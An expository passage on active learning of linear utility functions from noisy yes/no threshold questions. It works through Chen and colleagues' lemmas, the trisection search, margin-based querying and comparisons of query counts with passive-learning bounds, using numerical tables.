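With a tilt of 0.1, the learner's classifier is right about 71.1% of the time and the best classifier about 71.2%, yet the utility error is 0.1 on a scale where v spans only two units. The accuracies are close because the two classifiers disagree only inside the wedges, which hold 3.2% of the inputs, and even there the best classifier is right 51.7% of the time and the learner's 48.3%.

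If both classifiers are tested on the same randomly chosen answers, the gap between them reaches two standard errors only after about 113,000 answers. Halving the tilt multiplies that number by eight, the same 1/ε³ growth as for a single threshold with random cases.

More features make accuracy even less informative, because more of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any boundary through its centre. With ten features and the same noise, the best classifier is right only 61.8% of the time, and a tilt of 0.1 lowers accuracy by 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.11.

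Without noise, the best classifier is never wrong, so excess error equals disagreement. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, use this relation for inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, where a classifier's error rate equals its angle from the true one divided by π, whatever the number of features. A classifier within one percentage point of perfect is then off by at most about 0.03 radians, whereas in the noisy disc a classifier within one point of the best can be off by 0.31 radians.

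The excess error grows like the square of the angle θ when the reliability of the answers grows linearly with distance from the boundary. More generally, if the chance of a yes moves away from one half like the distance to the power k − 1, as in the earlier table of rates, the excess error grows like θ^k. This is because the disputed region grows like θ and the excess error from each disputed input grows like θ^(k−1). Wang and Singh (2014), in *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition*, assume a similar inequality, in which the excess error is at least a constant times a power of the angle. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) states the same condition with disagreement in place of the angle, which makes little difference when the two are proportional. The angle is of the order of the excess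 error when k = 1, its square root when k = 2, and its cube root when k = 3, so accuracy determines the angle less tightly as k grows.

### From excess error back to direction and intercept

The disc calculation starts from a known tilt. A learner instead has to infer from a small excess error that its error in v is small, and it doesn't know the intercept. Chen and colleagues show in two lemmas that a wrong intercept can't make up for a boundary's wrong direction.

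They divide everything by the length of w, which changes no prediction. The best classifier for level b then says yes when w̃·x ≥ β, where w̃ has length 1 and β = (μ + b)/‖w‖. The learner's classifier has its own direction ŵ, also of length 1, and its own intercept β̂. If its excess error is e, then

- the angle between ŵ and w̃ is O(√e) (Lemma 5), and
- the gap between β̂ and β is O(√e) (Lemma 6).

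The lemmas hold for small e, when the question is close to balanced. The inputs can be unevenly distributed, as long as their density stays between two positive multiples of the uniform density.

The proof of Lemma 5 starts from two boundaries that meet at an angle θ. Sliding the learner's boundary sideways shrinks one of the two disputed regions but enlarges the other. Even in the most favourable position, a disputed triangle remains, and only its side opposite θ shrinks to zero as θ does. Chen and colleagues fit a rectangle inside this triangle, with one side along the true boundary and a height h proportional to tan θ. An input at height γ above the boundary adds at least a constant times γ to the excess error. Integrating γ from 0 to h gives h²/2, so the excess error is at least a constant times tan² θ. Taking square roots gives the lemma.

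The constant in Lemma 5 isn't reliable, because the last line of the proof drops the two constants that describe the inputs and the noise, as well as the width of the rectangle, which shrinks as features are added. Restoring the width makes the bound on the angle grow like the fourth root of d, the number of features. For a fixed d, the order √e is right.

For Lemma 6, the proof introduces a third classifier that has the true direction and the learner's intercept. Turning the learner's boundary into this position changes the excess error only a little, because Lemma 5 has already limited the angle. The new boundary is parallel to the true one, so the two disagree on a strip of width Δ, where Δ is the error in the intercept. The cost again rises in proportion to the distance from the true boundary, so the strip contributes at least a constant times Δ². Chen and colleagues end up with an inequality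 of the form

e ≥ A·Δ² − B·(e + √e·Δ),

and this can only hold if Δ is at most of order √e. On the disc, a boundary shifted by 0.1 without any tilt disagrees with the best one on 6.4% of inputs and loses only 0.3 points of accuracy.

A utility error of ε therefore requires an excess error of order ε². To be safe, Chen and colleagues aim slightly lower, at a constant times ε²/ln²(1/ε), where the constant shrinks like 1/d. This target determines how many questions their method needs.

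The paper confuses disagreement with excess error in its first remark, which is an argument that a passive learner needs at least on the order of d/ε³ answers. One step assumes that two weight vectors an angle ε apart disagree on a fraction of about ε² of the inputs. By the calculation above, they disagree on a fraction ε/π, and the excess error is of order ε². The version that Chen and colleagues published in *Management Science* has the same mistake.

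The conclusion still holds because the other step contains a matching mistake. It uses d/a^(3/2) as about the number of answers passive learning needs to reduce the disagreement to a, but that is the number needed to reduce the excess error to a. Castro and Nowak's simulations are consistent with this, since the passive learner's excess error fell as n^(−2/3). Using excess error in both steps gives a count of d/(ε²)^(3/2) = d/ε³, at least for a learner that doesn't know the shape of the noise.

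### Recovering the scale from two levels

Even the best possible classifier leaves v partly undetermined. Suppose two doctors agree on which patients should get 2.6 mg, but for every other patient the second doctor's average dose is twice as far from 2.6 mg as the first's. The second would give an average of 3.4 mg where the first would give 3.0 mg, and 1.8 mg where the first would give 2.2 mg. Their boundaries at 2.6 mg are identical, so the same classifier is best for both.

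Multiplying a classifier's weights and intercept by the same positive number does not change its predictions. The learner can estimate the direction w̃ and the number β = (μ + b)/α, where α is the length of w. The equation for β has two unknowns, α and μ.

A second level supplies the missing equation. If the learner trains one classifier at level b₁ and another at level b₂, then

β₁ = (μ + b₁)/α and β₂ = (μ + b₂)/α.

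Subtracting the first from the second gives β₂ − β₁ = (b₂ − b₁)/α, and therefore

α = (b₂ − b₁)/(β₂ − β₁) and μ = αβ₁ − b₁.

The two boundaries are parallel, and as with contour lines on a map, the closer together they are, the steeper the slope. The learner then multiplies the estimated direction by α to get the weights.

Chen and colleagues run their simulations with α = 2 and μ = −2.5. If the two levels are 2.4 and 2.6, then β₁ = (−2.5 + 2.4)/2 = −0.05 and β₂ = (−2.5 + 2.6)/2 = 0.05, and the formula gives α = 0.2/0.1 = 2, the value used in the simulations.

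Now suppose each β can be off by 0.005 either way. The gap between them can be anything from 0.09 to 0.11, which puts α anywhere from 1.82 to 2.22. An error of 0.005 in β shifts a boundary by only 0.01 in units of utility, but through α it can produce a utility error of 0.22 at the edge of the ball. The intercept suffers much less, and μ stays between −2.51 and −2.49. The damage comes from dividing by a small difference, so levels further apart reduce it:

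| Levels b₁ and b₂ | True β₁ and β₂ | Range of α when each β may be off by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.48 and 2.52 | −0.01 and 0.01 | 1.33 to 4.00 |
| 2.4 and 2.6 | −0.05 and 0.05 | 1.82 to 2.22 |
| 2.0 and 3.0 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
| 1.5 and 3.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.98 to 2.02 |

Levels that are farther apart give better results in this table, but a level far from the middle gives an unbalanced question, and the guarantees for skipping depend on nearly balanced questions. The analysis by Chen and colleagues therefore keeps the levels at most 0.1/√(d − 1) apart. With ten features, that limit is 0.033, which is closer than the levels in the first row.

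The guarantee still holds in the long run, because the levels stay fixed while the errors in β shrink with √e, but the error in α gains a further factor of √d. The simulations instead allowed a gap of up to 0.5. With errors of 0.005, that would keep α within about 6% of its true value.

The scale can also be found from how consistent the answers are, since a doctor whose doses change faster from patient to patient gives clear-cut answers closer to the boundary. This requires the learner to know or estimate how noisy the doctor is, which using two threshold levels does not. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) tests this in simulations with comparison questions. When the method estimated the size of the noise together with the utilities, the errors in both fell towards zero as the number of questions grew. When it fixed the size of the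 noise at a wrong value, the error in the utilities depended heavily on that value.

### When perfect accuracy says nothing about the weights

A similar problem arises with reward models, the scoring functions that engineers fit to people's choices between chatbot replies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the main test of these models is accuracy, or how often they rank two replies in the same order as the true reward does. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give the wrong scores, for instance by doubling every true score.

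*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that neither a small error in ranking pairs nor a small squared error in the scores implies the other. To show that squared error can be small when ranking error isn't, the proof uses a model that misses every true reward by the same tiny amount, up or down at random. This model can misorder many pairs of replies that are equally good or nearly so.

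For linear utilities, Ge and colleagues define one measure for each goal. The first, e₁, is disagreement, the chance that the estimated and true utilities rank a new pair differently when noise is left out. The second, e₂, is the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. They assume that no weight is negative and, like Zilberstein and colleagues, that the weights add up to one.

When people answer without noise, e₁ is easy to make small. Ge and colleagues show that (m + log(1/δ))/ε random comparisons are enough, up to a constant factor, where m is the number of features. This holds for any distribution of pairs, because the learner only has to predict well on pairs from the same distribution it learned from.

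No such guarantee exists for e₂. In their Theorem 8, one option in every pair is better on every feature. For example, if someone is choosing between pairs of flats and one flat is always both larger and quieter, they will pick that flat whether they care about size, quietness or both. Every allowed weight vector therefore predicts every choice correctly, so e₁ is zero before the learner asks any questions.

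The weights stay unknown however many choices the learner sees, because a person who cares only about size, with weights (1, 0), gives the same answers as a person who cares only about quiet, with weights (0, 1). These two points are √2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both. Any method must therefore have an e₂ of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2, for one of the two people.

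In a talk on the paper, Ge and colleagues give a simpler example, in which every question is about the same pair. The learner can soon predict the answer perfectly, but it finds out only which side of a single boundary the weights are on.

If the learner knows the distribution of the noise in a person's choices, it can infer how far apart two flats are in utility from how often the person mistakenly picks the worse one.

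The lemmas of Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that inputs turn up everywhere in the ball, so that any wrong boundary puts some of them on the wrong side. Real patients may not be spread out this way. If heavier patients in the clinic were always younger, all the patients would lie along a single line in the space of features. Any boundary that crossed this line at the right point, with "yes" on the correct side, would predict the doctor's answers equally well, so the learner could not tell how much of the dose was due to weight and how much to age.

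## Which inputs should the learner skip, and what must it settle first?

The learner should skip inputs whose answers it can already predict. To predict answers, it first needs at least a rough boundary between the yeses and the noes, and it can't find one until it has seen both. Suppose the learner starts by asking the doctor whether each patient's dose is at least 6 mg. Nearly every answer is no, so the learner finds out little about how the dose varies with age or weight. If one answer in 1,000 is yes, the learner needs 1,000 questions on average to get its first yes, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 answers are all no.

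### When almost every answer is no

Choosing which inputs to ask about doesn't always greatly reduce the number of questions, as Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005). In his example, all inputs lie on the edge of a circle and the answers contain no mistakes. Suppose the edge is divided into 100 arcs that each hold 1% of the inputs. A straight line can separate any one arc from the rest, so the yeses could all be in any one arc, and a no rules out only the arc it came from. To have an even chance of finding the right arc, the learner must ask about roughly half of them, however it picks. If each arc holds a share *a* of the inputs, the learner needs on the order of 1/*a* questions, as does a passive learner.

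The same circle is easier to learn when the line splits the inputs more evenly. If 30% of inputs get a yes, it takes about four random questions to get both a yes and a no. With 1,000 inputs to choose from, bisection along the edge then takes about 20 more questions to find the two places where the answers change.

Dasgupta also describes a way around this problem that depends on the input distribution. Suppose a small share τ of the inputs belong to a different group, in which every candidate boundary gives balanced answers. The learner can bisect within that group and use the result to locate the rare yeses, but it has to wait for about 1/τ inputs before one from the group appears.

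*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) generalises the arcs with a measure called the star number. This is the largest number of inputs for which some classifier has, for each input, a rival that disagrees with it on that input and none of the others. The star number is 2 for a threshold on one feature, because a rival that changes the answer far from the threshold also changes the answers in between. It is infinite for straight lines in a plane. With error-free answers and an allowed classifier error of e, the learner needs at least about as many questions in the worst case as the smaller of the star number and 1/e. Bisection therefore works for every threshold on one feature, but no method does as well for every line in a plane.

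More features make the problem worse. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) consider error-free answers about inputs whose d features follow independent normal distributions. If a share p of the answers are yes, a classifier that always predicts no has an error rate of p. The paper proves that even halving this error takes about d/(p log m) questions, up to logarithmic factors in 1/p, where m is the number of inputs the learner can choose from.

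The theorem shows that the learner needs roughly d times the 1/p questions it takes to get a first yes, where d is the number of features. Before this result, it had seemed possible that the learner could finish quickly after its first yes. With 100 features and p = 0.01, the learner needs about 10,000 questions, before logarithmic factors, instead of about 100.

When there are many features, two random inputs are almost always close to perpendicular, typically within about 6 degrees for d = 100. Finding one input that gets a yes therefore gives the learner little help in finding the next. The learner needs about d yeses before the average of those inputs points roughly in the direction of w.

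The noes also carry some information, which makes this hard to prove. Diakonikolas and colleagues get round the difficulty by counting:

- A learner that had halved the error could find d yeses with only a few more questions for each, so it is enough to show that finding many yeses is expensive.
- If k inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, a boundary with a random direction gives a yes to all of them with probability of about p^k, as if the answers were independent.
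- However the learner picks its r questions, its k yeses can fall among them in at most (2.72·r/k)^k ways. Its chance of finding k yeses is therefore at most about (2.72·r·p/k)^k.

For p = 0.001, k = 10 and 1,000 questions, that chance is about two in a million if we ignore the logarithms. It stays negligible until r approaches k/p. The argument works only if every group of k inputs in the pool is nearly perpendicular, which holds for k up to about d/log m. It fails when the pool grows exponentially with d, because the pool then contains something close to any input the learner might need, and choosing from it is much like composing inputs.

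### Why balance still matters when answers are noisy

Both lower bounds assume error-free answers. When answers fade to a coin flip near the boundary, the learner needs many questions there anyway, and finding the rare yeses may no longer take most of the questions. The bounds in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* no longer depend on the star number when the noise is heavy. As the fading approaches the straight-line case, these bounds approach d/e questions for an excess error of e, ignoring logarithmic factors, whether or not the answers are balanced.

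An unbalanced question therefore doesn't stop the learner from reaching a small excess error, but that error is then weak evidence that it has learned the direction of w. On the noisy disc described earlier, suppose v(x) exceeds the level for only 1% of inputs. A classifier that always predicts no is only 0.03 percentage points less accurate than the best one, although it contains no information about the direction of w. At a balanced level, the same excess error would limit the tilt of the boundary to about 0.05 radians.

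The learner can avoid all this by lowering the level in the question from 6 mg to about 2.6 mg, which makes yeses roughly as common as noes. Someone training a classifier to spot a rare disease on scans can't balance the answers this way. Chen and colleagues build their algorithm around the ability to change the level. The learner first searches for two levels close to the balanced one, then finds the boundary at each level while skipping most inputs, and finally combines the two boundaries into an estimate of v.

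### What the algorithm takes for granted

The guarantees rest on three assumptions, which Chen and colleagues label A1 to A3.

Under A1, the length of w and the size of μ are both at most some number B. The learner has to know B because it searches between −B and B for the balanced level.

Under A2, inputs arrive independently from one distribution that meets the density condition for Lemmas 5 and 6, so they turn up everywhere in the unit ball. This is weaker than the requirement in some earlier work that inputs be exactly uniform. It still rules out yes/no features, such as whether a patient smokes, because they leave most of the ball empty.

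A3 makes the earlier conditions on the noise exact. The median is zero, the density never exceeds a ceiling, and between −2 and 2 it never drops below a positive floor. Each limit is a constant divided by the length of w. These conditions make the reliability of the answers grow in proportion to the margin. The paper's simulations use noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, which violates A3 because the density is zero outside that range. The violation seems harmless, since it only makes the answers about distant inputs certain.

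### Searching for a balanced level

As the level rises, the share of yeses over all arriving inputs falls, and the learner has to find the balanced level, where that share crosses one half. Chen and colleagues use trisection search, which tests two levels at a time, one third and two thirds of the way along the current range. At least one of them is always a sixth of the range or more away from the balanced level. Plain bisection tests only the midpoint, and if that happened to be the balanced level, the answers would stay at 50–50 and the learner would never find out which half to discard.

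The learner skips nobody at this stage. It asks about one arriving input at the lower test level, about the next at the upper one, and so on. After n̂ answers at each level, it puts a confidence interval around each observed share of yeses:

share ± √( ln(8n²/δ) / (2n̂) )

Here n counts the pairs of questions since the search began, and δ is the allowed chance that the search fails. The round ends as soon as one interval lies entirely above or below one half. The learner discards the bottom third of the range if the interval lies above one half, because the level is then too low, and the top third if it lies below. The next round starts with two new test levels, and the search stops when the range is narrow enough.

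The search can lose the balanced level only if some interval misses the true share of yeses. Each interval does so with probability at most δ/(4n²), so the total over both levels and every n is at most 0.82δ. The n² inside the logarithm keeps the sum finite, so the learner can safely check the intervals after every pair of answers.

The next table shows a search with the settings of the paper's two-feature simulations, where the balanced level is 2.5, δ is 0.1 and the search stops once the range is at most 0.5 wide. We assume that B = 3 and that no interval is wrong. The question counts are rough estimates.

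| Round | Range | Levels tested | Discarded | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to 3 | −1 and 1 | bottom third | 40 |
| 2 | −1 to 3 | 0.33 and 1.67 | bottom third | 50 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 3 | 1.22 and 2.11 | bottom third | 110 |
| 4 | 1.22 to 3 | 1.81 and 2.41 | bottom third | 390 |
| 5 | 1.81 to 3 | 2.21 and 2.60 | bottom third | 2,400 |
| 6 | 2.21 to 3 | 2.47 and 2.74 | top third | 4,000 |
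| 7 | 2.21 to 2.74 | 2.39 and 2.56 | bottom third | 19,000 |

The search ends with the levels 2.39 and 2.74, after about 26,000 questions. Most of these questions come in the last round, where both test levels are close to the balanced one. As with a single threshold, the number of answers needed grows as one over the square of the distance from the balanced level.

In the theory, the search continues until the range is within the limit of 0.1/√(d − 1) given earlier, which takes on the order of d log(d/δ) questions. For two features the limit is 0.1, and continuing the same search that far would take about 700,000 questions. No doctor would answer that many, although the number doesn't depend on ε and so doesn't affect the rate as ε shrinks.

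The range has to narrow as features are added because, as noted earlier, more of the ball then lies close to any boundary through its centre. With 100 features, a boundary 0.1 from the centre leaves about 16% of evenly spread inputs on its smaller side. At a distance of 0.3, it leaves about 0.1%. Lemma 1 of the paper shows that the boundary for the balanced level is within a constant times 1/√d of the centre. (The text describes this level as close to μ, but with the minus sign in the formula for v it is close to −μ.)

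### Asking only near the boundary

The learner now fixes the level at one end of the range and looks for the boundary there. The method adapts the idea of asking only about inputs close to the current estimate of the boundary, which comes from *Margin Based Active Learning* (Balcan, Broder and Zhang, 2007). Chen and colleagues add an intercept to the boundary because neither level is exactly balanced.

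The learner begins with a warm-up sample, in which it asks about every input that arrives, and fits the linear classifier that gets the fewest of these answers wrong. The sample has K/e₀² answers, where e₀ is the excess error allowed at this point and K is a constant discussed below. The learner then works in rounds. In round k it

1. halves the allowed excess error, to e_k = e₀/2^k;
2. draws a band around the current boundary that extends a constant times √e_k to each side;
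3. asks about each arriving input inside the band and skips all the others, until it has K·d/e_k answers;
4. fits a new classifier to the answers from this round alone.

The rounds stop when e_k falls to the target. The next table shows the schedule for the simulations' starting error of 0.2 and band constant of 1. It assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over the unit disc and that the estimated boundary passes through the disc's centre. The simulations set K to d plus the logarithm of the query count, so K is about 12 for two features and 20,000 questions.

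| Round | Allowed excess error | Width of band on each side | Share of inputs asked about | Questions | Inputs seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 0.2 | no band | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 39.6% | 240 | 610 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.224 | 28.2% | 480 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 20.0% | 960 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.112 | 14.2% | 1,920 | 13,500 |
| 5 | 0.00625 | 0.079 | 10.1% | 3,840 | 38,200 |

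By the end of round 5, the learner has asked 7,740 questions and seen about 59,000 inputs. Each round, the number of questions doubles and the share of inputs inside the band shrinks by a factor of about √2, so the number of inputs seen grows by a factor of about 2.8.

### Why the skipped inputs don't matter

At the start of a round, the current classifier has a small excess error. By Lemmas 5 and 6, described earlier, the direction and intercept of its boundary are off by at most a constant times the square root of that error, so the true boundary lies close to the estimated one throughout the ball. If the band is wide enough to contain the true boundary, every input outside the band is on the same side of both boundaries, so the current classifier already predicts the more likely answer there.

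Only the band can then contribute to the excess error:

excess error = (share of inputs in the band) × (excess error within the band).

In round 5 the band holds about 10% of the inputs, so an overall excess error of 0.00625 requires an excess error of only 0.062 within the band. Chen and colleagues use a general bound of about d/a² answers to reach an excess error of a, whatever the noise. Raising a from 0.00625 to 0.062 reduces the number of answers by a factor of about 100.

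The proof as written has a gap here. It shows that the old classifier agrees with the best one outside the band, then applies the formula to the new classifier. But the new classifier is fitted only to answers from inside the band, and nothing in the algorithm keeps its boundary there. Restricting the algorithm to boundaries that stay inside the band would close the gap without ever excluding the best classifier.

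The band constant also matters. Before round k, the classifier may have an excess error of 2e_k. On the noisy disc, this allows a tilt of about √(3π × 2e_k), or 4.3√e_k, so the true boundary could be about that far away at the edge of the disc. A band with a constant of 1 reaches only √e_k and could miss part of the true boundary. Utility is steeper in the simulations, so a constant of about 3 would be enough there.

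With a constant of 4.3, the band would cover the whole disc in round 1, and the learner would still query 43% of the inputs in round 5. The narrow band in the simulations presumably works because a fitted classifier is usually much more accurate than its worst-case guarantee.

### What Lemma 3 guarantees

Lemma 3 puts the rounds together. It requires a nearly balanced level, a large enough band constant, a K of at least order d + log log(1/e) + log(1/δ), and a warm-up target of √e, where e is now the final target. For small e and large d, it then guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ,

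- the final classifier has an excess error of at most e;
- the learner asks O(K·d/e) questions;
- it sees Õ(K·√d/e^(3/2)) inputs, provided that e is no larger than about 1/d.

The warm-up target is √e because reaching it takes K/(√e)² = K/e answers, which is no more than the last round needs. A more accurate warm-up would require more answers than the rounds themselves do.

The general bound of d/a² overstates what a passive learner needs, because the learner can use the fact that answers become more reliable away from the boundary. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) establishes the best possible rate for a passive learner, closing a gap of a logarithmic factor that had been open for twenty years. Tsybakov noise is the standard name for answers that get gradually closer to a coin flip. It has a parameter α, and a lower α means that a larger share of inputs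 get nearly random answers. (In the earlier table of rates, α is 1/k.) The best passive rate is (d + log(1/δ))/e^(2−α), which is about d/e^(3/2) in the straight-line case, where α = 1/2.

With K proportional to d, Lemma 3 gives about d²/e questions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this is fewer than the passive count of d/e^(3/2) only when e is below 1/d². The excess error must therefore be below 0.01 for 10 features and below 0.0001 for 100. The extra factor of d may come from the analysis rather than the problem. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, report that margin-based methods need only about d/e questions when the boundary passes through the centre.

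### From two classifiers to a utility function

The learner runs the warm-up and all the rounds twice, once at each level from the trisection search. The two-level formula given earlier then turns the gap between the two intercepts into the scale of v. That gap can't be too small, because the search removes exactly a third of its range at each step and so stops with the levels at least two thirds of the permitted distance apart. The search and the two runs may each fail with probability δ/3, which adds up to δ.

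The algorithm takes the direction of w from the run at the lower level and only the intercept from the other run. It therefore uses half of the questions near the boundary to estimate a single number. Averaging the two directions would require no extra questions and should reduce the error.

### Can a computer find the best fit?

Every round requires finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes. Li and Zhang note that this is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every dataset with many features. With two features, a computer can try every possible division, because a straight line can divide 3,840 points into yeses and noes in only about 15 million ways. With ten features, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways, which is too many to try.

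Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of a yes and runs quickly. They drop the limits on the weights and the intercept, then rescale the result. Lemma 3 doesn't cover this version, because the lemma's proof requires the classifier with the fewest mistakes.

The proof is hard to extend to fast methods because, as Li and Zhang explain, the usual argument requires a classifier with a small error rate inside the band. Under fading noise, such a classifier may not exist. In round 5 on the noisy disc, even the best classifier is right only about 52% of the time inside the band.

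Li and Zhang do have a method that provably runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Instead of counting mistakes, it uses a smooth penalty with many hills and valleys. They prove that any point where the penalty levels off gives a classifier close to the best one or to its exact opposite, and a small extra sample of answers shows which. The learner moves downhill on this penalty and asks about only a small share of the inputs it sees. The number of questions is about

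d / e^((8 − 6α)/(3α − 1)), for α above 1/3.

In the straight-line case this is d/e¹⁰ questions, compared with about d/e for methods that find the exact fit. At e = 0.01, leaving out constants, that is 10²⁰ questions per feature instead of 100. An earlier polynomial-time method, also by Zhang and Li, has no guarantee in the straight-line case because it requires α above 1/2. Both of their methods assume a boundary through the centre, so neither could directly replace the fitting step at two different levels.

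These guarantees may be too pessimistic for a doctor's answers, because they allow the noise to differ arbitrarily between inputs at the same distance from the boundary. In Chen and colleagues' model, the chance of a yes at a given level depends only on v(x). Their simulations use uniform noise, which makes this chance linear near the boundary. The middle of a logistic curve matches that line closely, and the match improves as the band narrows.

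## How many answers does skipping save?

Lemma 3 counts the questions behind one accurate classifier. Theorem 1, the main result of Chen and colleagues, counts the questions behind the whole utility function. For small enough ε and large enough d, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the estimate is within ε of v(x) for every allowed input, after

n = O( d³ · log(d·log(d/ε)/δ) · log²(1/ε) / ε² ) questions

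among

m = O( d³ · log(d·log(d/ε)/δ) · log³(1/ε) / ε³ ) inputs.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner sees about d³/ε³ inputs and asks a question on about d³/ε² of them. At ε = 0.01, that is roughly one input in a hundred.

### From one classifier to the whole function

The theorem follows from Lemma 3 once the learner knows how small to make the excess error e. By Lemmas 5 and 6, each boundary's direction and intercept are off by at most a constant times √e. The learner then divides by the small gap between the two intercepts to get the scale, which multiplies the error by about √d. The utility error is therefore at most a constant times √(d·e), and it stays below ε if e is of order ε²/d. Putting this value into Lemma 3, with K proportional to d, gives

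- questions: K·d/e becomes d · d · (d/ε²) = d³/ε²;
- inputs: K·√d/e^(3/2) becomes d · √d · (d/ε²)^(3/2) = d³/ε³.

The squared and cubed logarithms come from a safety margin. The constant in front of √(d·e) depends on how unevenly the inputs are spread and on the shape of the noise, and the learner is given neither. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the target for e by a further ln²(1/ε), which would be unnecessary if the constant were known. As ε shrinks, ln(1/ε) eventually exceeds any constant, so the guarantee holds whatever the constant is. At ε = 0.01, this margin multiplies the number of questions by 21 and the number of inputs by 98.

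"Small enough ε" is also a much stricter condition than it sounds. Lemma 6's upper bound on the intercept error is at least 6,383·√e, even for perfectly even inputs, while the actual error for a shifted boundary on the noisy disc described earlier is about 1.8·√e. If the learner aimed for an excess error of exactly ε²/(d·ln²(1/ε)), the constants in the proofs would guarantee a utility error of ε only for ε below 10^(−2,000). The theorem describes how the number of questions grows, but it isn't suitable for estimating how many a learner will need.

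### What a passive learner needs

An estimate of v that is within ε everywhere also gives a classifier, which can differ from the best one only on inputs where v(x) is within ε of b. As with the tilted line on the disc, its excess error is at most of order ε². So a passive learner needs at least as many answers to estimate v to within ε as it does to reach an excess error of order ε².

For an excess error of e, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* gives a lower bound of d/e^(3/2) for passive learning, which matches the best passive rate given earlier. When e is of order ε², the bound becomes d/ε³, the figure Chen and colleagues give.

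An extreme example shows where the power 3/2 comes from. Suppose that 99% of a clinic's patients are of one kind, for whom the doctor always says yes. The other 1% are split equally among d rare kinds, and for each rare kind the doctor says yes either 50.5% or 49.5% of the time. Predicting the less likely answer for every rare kind lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on 1% of patients, which is an excess error of 0.0001. To do much better, the learner has to find out which answer is more likely for most of the rare kinds, and this takes on the order of 10,000 answers per kind. A passive learner sees a given rare kind about once in 100·d patients, so it needs about 1,000,000·d answers in total. A learner that skips the common patients needs about 10,000·d. With e = 0.0001, these counts are d/e^(3/2) and d/e.

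The lower bound is for the class of problems in which the best classifier is linear and, for every γ, the share of inputs whose chance of a yes is within γ of one half is at most a constant times γ. The inputs may otherwise have any distribution, and the noise may differ from one input to the next. For every passive method, some problem in this class requires about d/e^(3/2) answers.

Chen and colleagues study a narrower class. Their assumption A2 requires inputs to occur everywhere in the ball, which rules out the clinic above. The general bound therefore doesn't settle how many answers a passive learner needs in Theorem 1's model. The argument for 1/ε³ in that model is instead the counting argument from the single-threshold problem, which applies only if the learner doesn't know the shape of the noise.

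In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues claimed that passive learning needs Ω(1/ε⁴) answers, but they lowered this to Ω(1/ε³) in the published version. The higher figure comes from substituting an excess error of ε² for e in the general bound of d/e², which allows for the worst possible noise, while the noise in their model is milder. At ε = 0.01, the correction reduces the claimed saving from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

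For classification, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* proves that a saving of this size is possible in the straight-line case under any input distribution, not just when inputs are evenly spread. A learner that chooses which inputs to ask about needs fewer answers by a factor of about 1/√e. The learner sorts inputs into groups whose members nearly always share the same best prediction, then asks about different members of a group until the majority answer is clear. If a group takes too many questions, the learner gives up on it, since a wrong prediction reduces accuracy only slightly when the answers are so evenly split. The paper leaves open how many inputs the learner has to see, but describes the number as likely to be large.

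### Does the guarantee beat the passive bound?

If we ignore constants and logarithms, d³/ε² is smaller than d/ε³ only when ε is below 1/d², which is 0.25 for two features and 0.01 for ten.

| Features d | Error ε | Guarantee with skipping, d³/ε² | Passive lower bound, d/ε³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10 million | 10 million |
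| 10 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 10 billion |

Including the factor of ln²(1/ε) makes the condition stricter still. For ten features, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 instead of 0.01.

In the row with ten features and ε = 0.1, the bounds from the two proofs are too far apart to establish that skipping saves answers. The best learner that may skip inputs still never needs more answers than the best passive one, because it can always choose to ask about every input.

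At least one of the three factors of d in the guarantee is probably unnecessary. Lemma 3 uses d²/e answers, although about d/e are enough when the boundary passes through the centre. Wang and Singh prove that, for evenly spread inputs and fixed noise constants, every method needs at least about d/e answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if it composes its own inputs. If about d/e answers are also enough for boundaries slightly off the centre, the count in Theorem 1 drops to d²/ε².

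The number of answers can't drop much further, because a yes or no can't reveal more than the noisy value of u it comes from. Suppose the doctor named the dose each time, so that the learner saw u itself, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Inputs have length at most 1, so the squares of an input's d features add up to at most 1, and a typical feature is no larger than about 1/√d. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to numerical data, then estimates each weight from n answers with a variance of about σ²d/n. The d variances add up to σ²d²/n, so even with numerical answers, an error of ε takes about σ²d²/ε² of them.

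This minimum also applies to passive learners, and it exceeds the passive-learning bound of d/ε³ whenever ε is above 1/d. So even if d²/ε² questions are enough with skipping, these results prove no saving for ten features unless the target error is below about 0.1. Below that, the proven saving would be a factor of 1/(d·ε), which is 10 at ε = 0.01.

### What a skipped input costs

All these counts treat skipping as free. Chen and colleagues also consider a learner that pays 1 for each question and a smaller amount ρ for each input it skips. Leaving out the number of features and the logarithms, its total cost is about

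1/ε² + ρ/ε³,

while a learner that asks about everything pays about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01:

| Cost of a skip, ρ | Cost with skipping | Cost of asking about every input | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 50-fold |
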